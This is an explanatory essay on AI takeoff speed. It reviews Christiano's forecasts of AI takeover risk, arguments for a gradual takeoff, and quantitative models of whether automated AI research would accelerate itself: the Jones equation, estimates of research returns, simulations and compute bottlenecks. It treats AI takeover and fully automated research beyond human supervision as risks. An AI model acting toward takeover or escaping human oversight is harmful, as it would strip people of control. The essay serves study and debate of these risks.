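*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces Christiano's first lecture, which is mostly about the danger. He says "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and some risk even within six to twelve months. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, and says there is no quantitative model or set of comparable cases for estimating it. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

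These forecasts still describe a continuous takeoff. Christiano expects AI to supply more and better research labour, which leads to better AI and then to more labour. thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, he might have described almost the same world in 2016. But continuity might now give less warning. In 2018, Christiano already expected the critical period to last only a few years. He now worries that developers' risk assessments would not detect problems in time. He also fears that a company that did stop might have its most powerful system stolen.

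### Whether the economy could still double in four years first

If superintelligence arrives within a year, the economy will probably still be growing at close to its usual rate. This would contradict an important part of Christiano's 2018 view, that weaker AI would transform the economy first. Yudkowsky would have been closer to the truth on that point, even if AI's abilities had improved as smoothly as Christiano expected. Part of the Patel interview was about why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if the pace of progress had doubled.

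Christiano could still be right by the economic test, depending on how long the economy takes to respond. The table below assumes that world output grew by 3% a year until November 2026. It shows how fast output would then have to grow for a four-year doubling to finish by the time the first one-year doubling begins.

| Start of the first one-year doubling | Growth needed each year until then |
|---|---|
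| November 2027 | 83% |
| November 2028 | 37% |
| November 2029 | 25% |
| November 2030 | 19% |

If a superintelligence appeared in late 2027 and doubled world output in its first year, the takeoff would almost certainly count as fast, because a slow takeoff would require the economy to have grown by 83% in the year before. But a superintelligence would still need factories, power stations and robots before it could double world output, and governments might restrict what it could do. If the first one-year doubling did not begin until late 2030, prior growth of 19% a year would be enough for the takeoff to count as slow, even if AI had gone from human level to superintelligence in a few months.

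The result could be close under a forecast from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed a deliberate slowdown called Plan A. Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write that even this plan would involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year", with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The quoted phrase could mean that output doubles every year, in which case the test would depend on the preceding four years. It could also mean that the growth rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24% and so on.

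On the second reading, if the rate rises smoothly, Christiano's prediction would narrowly fail. The first one-year doubling would begin after about four years, and the first four-year doubling would finish roughly five weeks later. If the growth rate rose by 50% a year instead, the four-year doubling would finish after about 6.1 years, more than a year before the first one-year doubling began. The prediction holds if the growth rate rises by less than about 93% a year.

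## The case for a gradual takeoff

People expect a gradual takeoff for different reasons, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single AI project could outgrow everyone else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may improve very quickly but expect it to take decades to transform the economy. Noah Smith, another economist, is agnostic about whether AI will suddenly accelerate, and argues that the question matters less than people think.

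### Hanson on tools and shared improvements

The opening posts of the 2008 debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discuss an imaginary company called UberTool. Hanson supposes that it has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another, keeps its main improvements secret, and plans to carry on until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

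The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better computer tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had chosen the most powerful invention of the century, the computer, and saw its potential earlier than almost anyone. Yet his tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

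If intelligence works the same way, an AI's ability is the sum of many tools and pieces of knowledge, and no project can produce them all alone. According to Hanson, the best competitor tends to get far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead is smaller when firms need inputs from each other, share technical standards or can find out what their rivals are doing.

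Farming and industry fit the second description. Both changes were sudden by historical standards. Farming societies typically took many centuries to double their output, and industry cut that to decades within a few generations. Farmers displaced hunters, and industrial countries gained a great deal from their head start, but no single village or factory took over the world. Hanson thinks this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. By contrast, the form of life that all living things share seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors. His view is therefore compatible with a large and fairly quick rise in economic growth, as long as many firms and countries take part. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the pattern he expects, in which each invention provides the starting point for the next, from gears to steam engines to railways,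 over decades or centuries.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart was the wrong comparison, because a better mouse did not improve Engelbart's own brain. He thought human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not because they differed in how quickly their output became their next input. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than scientists do, especially if they thought the first to succeed would win everything. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human teams with good tools.

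Language models give each side some support. They learn from text by millions of people, much as Hanson would expect. But a trained model combines a vast amount of that knowledge in a single system that its owner can copy in full. If that system could produce the next thousand small insights by itself, the owner would no longer need the wider community.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the path from methods to use

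Narayanan and Kapoor make their main case for a gradual takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over several decades. They argue that AI's economic and social effects would be gradual even if progress in AI methods could be sped up without limit.

They separate inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from people's decisions to adopt those products. In their newsletter, now also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish early use by individuals from the changes that organisations and laws may need. The table below shows examples Narayanan gives in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference.

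| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Computing power and cost; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Reliability; the cost of learning from real mistakes |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn and change their habits |
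| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, changing laws and getting people to agree |

The evidence for a limit on how fast methods advance is the weakest. The number of machine learning papers has been doubling in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor question whether ideas are advancing at that rate. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI might help researchers escape this pattern. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that it could even bring unbounded speedups in methods, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely.

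The case for a gradual takeoff is stronger for products. By playing against itself, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop, in which better cars can collect better data, but it has taken more than two decades because companies can't safely let a car that drives badly practise on millions of real roads. Many offices have a milder version of this problem. Much of what their staff know has never been written down, and privacy rules may stop an AI company from learning it from every customer at once.

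Good test results can also hide serious faults. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other high-stakes institutions to remain cautious for reasons like this.

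On everyday use, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, and the estimated rise in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used it. Even an AI that did those tasks instantly would have freed at most 3.5% of working time until people gave it more to do. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but they show why the number of users can be a misleading measure of economic effect.

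Electricity is their main precedent for the last stage. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. The owners then had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Some institutions still resist much simpler improvements. American air traffic control relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

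### Whether intelligence gives power

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that, even without these delays, intelligence alone would give an AI control over the world. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

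In chess, people who team up with software add almost nothing, because the game rewards fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. In both areas, they suspect that much of the remaining error comes from chance and that good teams are already close to the limit.

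Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting contests, so it would be strange if humans had reached the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limit they propose isn't biological, since training, data and software can all improve human forecasts. Even if they are right, forecasting and persuasion are poor guides to work such as chip design or breaking into computers, where chance matters less. Comparing AI with people who have AI also reveals little about who is in control if the AI does nearly all the work and the people can't check it.

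The case for a gradual takeoff is stronger for knowledge that depends on experiments. Trials would take most of the time, as in Yudkowsky's vaccine example, and societies are unlikely to allow experiments on people as fast as AI could suggest them. This would slow medicine and government much more than mathematics or software.

### AI that helps with its own adoption

Factories had to wait for wiring and new machines, but a company can offer a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI began selecting the model automatically, so the barrier had been partly a matter of product design. Narayanan and Kapoor concede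 that instant release has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

A stronger objection to the gradual view is that AI could do much of the work of adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but a capable AI agent could connect itself to a firm's software, study its files, ask the staff how things are done and then train them. If it could use the same computer accounts as a remote employee, the firm might not need to reorganise much. New firms could also build everything around AI from the start and take business from slower, older ones.

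AI will not necessarily take as long to spread as electricity did, because it could eventually do some of the work of helping firms adopt it. So far, firms still need human help. In 2025, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. An AI that could replace those engineers would remove much of the delay inside firms, but it would do less about medical licensing, legal liability or a political dispute over whether to allow the technology.

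oliviahelens makes a different objection in *AI is not normal technology*. She agrees that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies, or that its later effects will be gradual too.

In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework applies "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

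In September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude leads, Narayanan warned against treating delegated tasks as evidence of an intelligence explosion. He noted that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they deliver software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, while people handle the hard-to-define work in between. That would keep a human bottleneck in AI research, which he welcomes because it also gives people a chance to supervise. He considers fully automated AI research, with no people in the loop, a reasonable target for regulation. This implies that the bottleneck would be partly a choice, and a company that feared losing to a rival might remove it.

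### Smith on why the dispute may matter less

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, which Smith published, Naam argues that AI's self-improvement loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Smith wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" whether or not there was an explosion in 2027. He developed this point on his blog, Noahpinion, in November 2026. In about three years, he wrote, AI had gone from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counted that as an intelligence explosion. If it kept improving at the same pace, he argued, it would be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

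He also doubts that slowing down would help much if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but AI would still reach the threshold. Only a complete halt would prevent that, and he does not believe anyone could arrange one. Once an explosion began, AI safety research would immediately fall behind.

Smith does not expect steady progress in AI to produce equally steady economic growth. A technology often has little effect on a business until it is good enough to adopt. Productivity then rises quickly for a short time, as studies have found for electrification and computer-controlled machines. This is compatible with the 40-year delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If each factory takes two years to change but factories start at different times over four decades, the whole economy changes slowly. It would change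 much faster if AI became worth adopting in many businesses at about the same time.

Smith gives too little weight to time. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. If he is right, even two extra years could be valuable, and the thirteen between 2027 and 2040 would be far more so. Smith accepts that slowing AI might let safety research catch up if progress is steady, but not if there is an explosion. By his own reasoning, then, people need to know which is more likely before they can judge whether a slowdown is worthwhile.

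He also says everyone agrees that AI is improving at a steady, rapid rate. METR's report on Anthropic makes that less certain, although the finding quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* covers only well-specified tasks.

### What would count against a gradual takeoff

Hanson's view would be hard to defend if one AI project got years ahead and its rivals could not catch up by copying, buying or rediscovering its methods. A lead of a few months would not be enough, since firms in ordinary industries often have one. It would be stronger evidence if a secretive laboratory used its own AI to improve many times faster than competitors with similar numbers of chips.

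Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to test. They call their basic claim almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are easier to test, although testing persuasion would require asking people to give up something that matters to them. In one experiment they criticise, the most a participant could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

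They also told the *AI 2027* forecasters that the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025. That outcome would not settle much, because Yudkowsky also expects the economy to look normal until shortly before a takeover. A better test is how long AI takes to become widely used for a job once it can do that job reliably. If hospitals, law firms and factories went from first trials to routine use within two or three years, and economic growth rose well above its usual range soon afterwards, the comparison with electricity would have failed. It would also fail if AI research ran without people and kept accelerating, and the resulting systems overcame the practical barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to hold them back.

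## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Researchers who try to calculate whether AI research would keep accelerating without people usually assume that AI can already do all of the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Any further progress then has to come from better algorithms, data and training methods. They call an intelligence explosion under these conditions a software intelligence explosion. Companies would keep buying chips, but researchers leave out this source of progress to study software improvement alone, because it is the fastest part of the feedback loop.

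### A toy model of the feedback loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, make AI twice as efficient to run, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes 50% longer than the last, so progress slows even as the workforce grows.

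Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the previous one. In theory, efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the first, the number of papers needed triples at every step while the workforce doubles, so progress slows. Progress speeds up in the second because the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the workforce.

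### The Jones equation

The usual formal version comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability, and let E stand for research effort. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is:

Rate of improvement in A = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

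The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve efficiency twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they improve it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, E^λ / A^β. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the growth rate for the same team halves each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

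While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate A^λ / A^β, or A^(λ − β). The growth rate then rises with A if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the version that fizzles and about 1.7 in the version that explodes. r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from work that people have already done, without waiting for AI to take over the research.

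The weakest step is replacing E with A. Chan and colleagues distinguish between making AI more efficient to run and making it more efficient to train. Halving the cost of running AI lets a company run twice as many copies, but halving the cost of training gives it a more capable system for the same money, and it is unclear how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this is also equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The improvement could be worth more than that, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Most estimates of r still use the cost of training because there is better data on it.

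### How quickly the pace would change

Chan and colleagues' example, in which progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, follows from this equation. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to halve the computing required for training. The example therefore starts at today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed when AI first takes over.

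The table compares their case with two others that start at the same pace. The entries are months since AI took over the research. In the last row, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, which is Eth and Davidson's figure for an r of 0.7.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2× efficiency | 4× | 8× | 32× | 512× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% | 4.5 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 17.2 |
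| 1 | 100% | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 40.5 |
| 0.7 | 135% | 4.5 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 44.8 | 179 |

With an r of 0.7, the ninth doubling comes after almost fifteen years. But progress could still be very fast in the first year, because automation might greatly speed up research before diminishing returns set in. Eth and Davidson suppose that efficiency doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. At the same r, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would then improve about thirtyfold in ten months, and much more slowly in later years. Eth and Davidson consider the thirtyfold gain roughly comparable to the recent yearly growth in AI capacity from all sources, including new chips.

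r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. The λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example is surprisingly high, since it implies that twice as many researchers would together make progress more than two and a half times as fast. A λ above 1 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take about 89% as long as the last, and the pace would take about 37 months to rise tenfold. Efficiency would have to improve about a millionfold to reach that pace, instead of a few hundredfold, so progress might reach some physical limit first.

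### Estimating r from past research

To estimate r, researchers compare how quickly AI methods have become more efficient with how quickly research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson give particular weight to image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for how much data game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

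Eth and Davidson also made a very rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm in one survey improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they advise readers to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

Eth and Davidson then raised their best guess for r to about 1 to 4. Improvements made after an AI's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, might as much as double r, and new capabilities not counted in efficiency figures might double it again. They halved the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing. That growth let researchers run more experiments each year and find new methods that work only at larger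 scales. These adjustments are judgement calls, and any one of them could move a typical estimate across the threshold of 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published further estimates in 2025, which Chan and colleagues report. The central values for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models are all between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

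Ho and Whitfill used the published literature in each field as a stand-in for research effort, which misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models depend on "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. Counting more outside work might raise r, because r depends on how fast effort has grown rather than how large it is. If academic research grew more slowly than the work they counted, total effort doubled fewer times than they estimated, for the same improvement in efficiency. Their efficiency figures are also averages over long periods, so they had to assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate.

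A second measure of effort counts computing for experiments as well as people. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and its spending on computing by a factor of about 3.7. If computing makes up two-thirds of research spending and each input is weighted by its share, total effort doubled about 1.7 times a year. Efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, so r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, is just below 1.

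Holding computing power fixed makes a much larger difference. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises total effort by 26%. The returns that matter for a software intelligence explosion then fall to a third of the original estimates, with the central value dropping from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. Ho and Whitfill found that all their estimates fell below 1 under this assumption. How far extra labour can make up for missing experiments is disputed, and these figures hold only if spending shares are a good guide to what each input contributes.

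Chan and colleagues give another reason to expect a lower r when the stock of chips is fixed. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise. Past estimates may therefore count progress that depended on more chips as the work of researchers. The equation may also fail at such speeds, since economists have tested it mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. It has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce would make enormous progress in five minutes.

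Ho and Whitfill concluded that experiments would help more than further statistical analysis of old data. Their suggestions include giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much each can improve AI, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Large-scale tests would be expensive, though, and few organisations have enough chips to run them.

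### A simulation with a ceiling

Forethought's August 2025 simulation, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, adds an initial jump in speed and a ceiling on how good software can become. It starts with an AI company that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become only about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. Many researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and they must all share the same chips. Earlier AI systems would also have already found some of the easier improvements.

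For r, Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer gain access to larger scales | 1.7 |
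| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden treat 1.2 as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their most questionable step is the reduction from 4 to 3 to account for fixed computing, because it is a cut of only a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill's calculation would give a cut of two-thirds. With that larger cut and everything else unchanged, the table's final figure would be about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller cut partly by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Companies have been making those runs larger, so more chips haven't let them do more experiments of that size.

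The limit on efficiency gains is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and suppose that training the first AI able to take over AI research would take about 10^28. AI could then become ten thousand times more efficient at learning before it matched people, although they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They think software could also become much more efficient than the brain, because people see little data in a lifetime and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and evolution may not have found the best way to learn. In total, they estimate that training could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient.

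They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork, and the gains would be far larger than any seen so far. For comparison, the computing needed to train a system like OpenAI's GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress begins to slow.

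Forethought's 60% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into twelve months comes from the simulation, and it depends less on the feedback loop than it might seem. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress without new chips would require six years of software progress. If r were fixed at 1, software progress would have to become at least six times as fast at the start and stay at that speed. Their range for the initial jump alone gives about a 60% chance of that.

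Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. In the simulation, three years of progress fit into four months about 40% of the time. With r fixed at 1, this would require an eighteenfold jump, and the chance would be only about 20%. The simulation also gives a chance of about 10% that ten years of progress fit into four months. With r fixed at 1, that would be impossible, because even the largest jump in the assumed range would be too small.

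Davidson and Houlden also got broadly the same result in a version where AI takes over the research gradually and in another where developers have to retrain each new system from scratch.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that AI can already do all of the research. He also objects that the Jones equation measures every researcher in the same units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

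In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of the tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

Making AI cheaper to run eventually stops increasing research output unless AI also learns to do more of the tasks. If AI were almost free but could do only half of them, people would concentrate on the other half. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, research output could then never exceed about six times what people would produce alone, or about 370 times if AI could do 90% of the tasks.

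For progress to keep accelerating, the supply of AI labour has to grow as well as its capability. Suppose a company's AI could do nearly every task, but its chips supplied only as much labour as its human staff. Total output could at most double, because the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, as Narayanan expects. Progress can still accelerate into an explosion if people's share of the tasks shrinks quickly enough.

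Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of r. Efficiency returns are how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are how many times the limit set by the remaining human tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up, so both have to be above 1.

He puts the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year, while AI became about 2.5 times more efficient at a fixed level of performance. The 2.5 figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the falling price of a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science and adjusted for cheaper hardware. That estimate alone would give efficiency returns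 of about 1.4. Another analysis by the same group would give about 0.1 if limited to improvements that work at any scale of computing.

The estimate for capability returns is much higher, at 3.45, but its interval is also wider, from 0.60 to 8.22. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

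This last estimate comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Using every task longer than one hour would reduce the capability returns to a little under 1.4. Assuming that extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another would have the same effect, though nobody has measured whether it can in AI research. With both changes, the returns would be only about 0.5. The case for fast enough capability growth is therefore less secure than the estimate of 3.45 suggests.

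To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew each of the model's six inputs at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times. In 49% of the draws, both returns were above 1. In 37%, only the capability returns were above 1, in 7% only the efficiency returns were, and in 7% neither was. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

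He has more confidence in his finding that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold AI research back. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%. AI companies could probably measure this rate much better than outsiders, since they know how much computing their own systems use for the same work.

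Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, but it also leaves out much of what could make one more likely. If AI became better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, the model would count this only as a cheaper way of doing an existing task. And because the model assumes that people always keep some of the work, it doesn't cover what would happen if AI took over all of it.

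## Whether compute, data or time would stop the acceleration

Tadepalli's model leaves open whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion. An AI company needs chips to run its AI researchers, test their ideas and train the next system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these uses as a separate input, along with data, and points out that any of these inputs could weaken the feedback loop if it grew too slowly. Each cycle of the loop also takes time, no matter how many chips a company has.

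### Computing power for experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. AI researchers who are short of chips might choose their experiments more carefully or run them at a smaller scale, which would make labour a substitute for computing power. But if testing an idea always takes a lot of computing power, a million extra researchers would mostly add untested ideas.

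Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table below shows a company's total research effort, relative to its starting level, if it multiplies its labour but keeps the same computing power for experiments. It uses the standard formula and weights the two inputs equally.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
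|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means once AI can do all of the research. If σ is above 1, AI labour eventually makes up for the missing experiments, and progress accelerates as long as r, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research effort has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill made this calculation when they cut their estimates of r to a third. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites data that put labour at around 70% of spending on research and development in general, and at that share an r of 1.5 would be just enough. If labour's share is only a third, r has to exceed 3.

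If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, as in the second row of the table, and progress could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as AI improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a human research team of fixed size could set off an explosion without help from AI.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as would be expected if the two are good substitutes. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more research computing per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

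But raw computing power may be the wrong measure, because an experiment may need to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs to show what works at that scale, and those runs have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

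So the same data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is either plausible or nearly impossible, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. The data are also poor. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They set it at a third of training computing throughout, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training computing on both sides of the second equation, so the very close fit is less impressive than it looks.

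The more optimistic estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. The second estimate stayed well below 1 in all their checks, but those checks all relied on similar assumptions about research computing.

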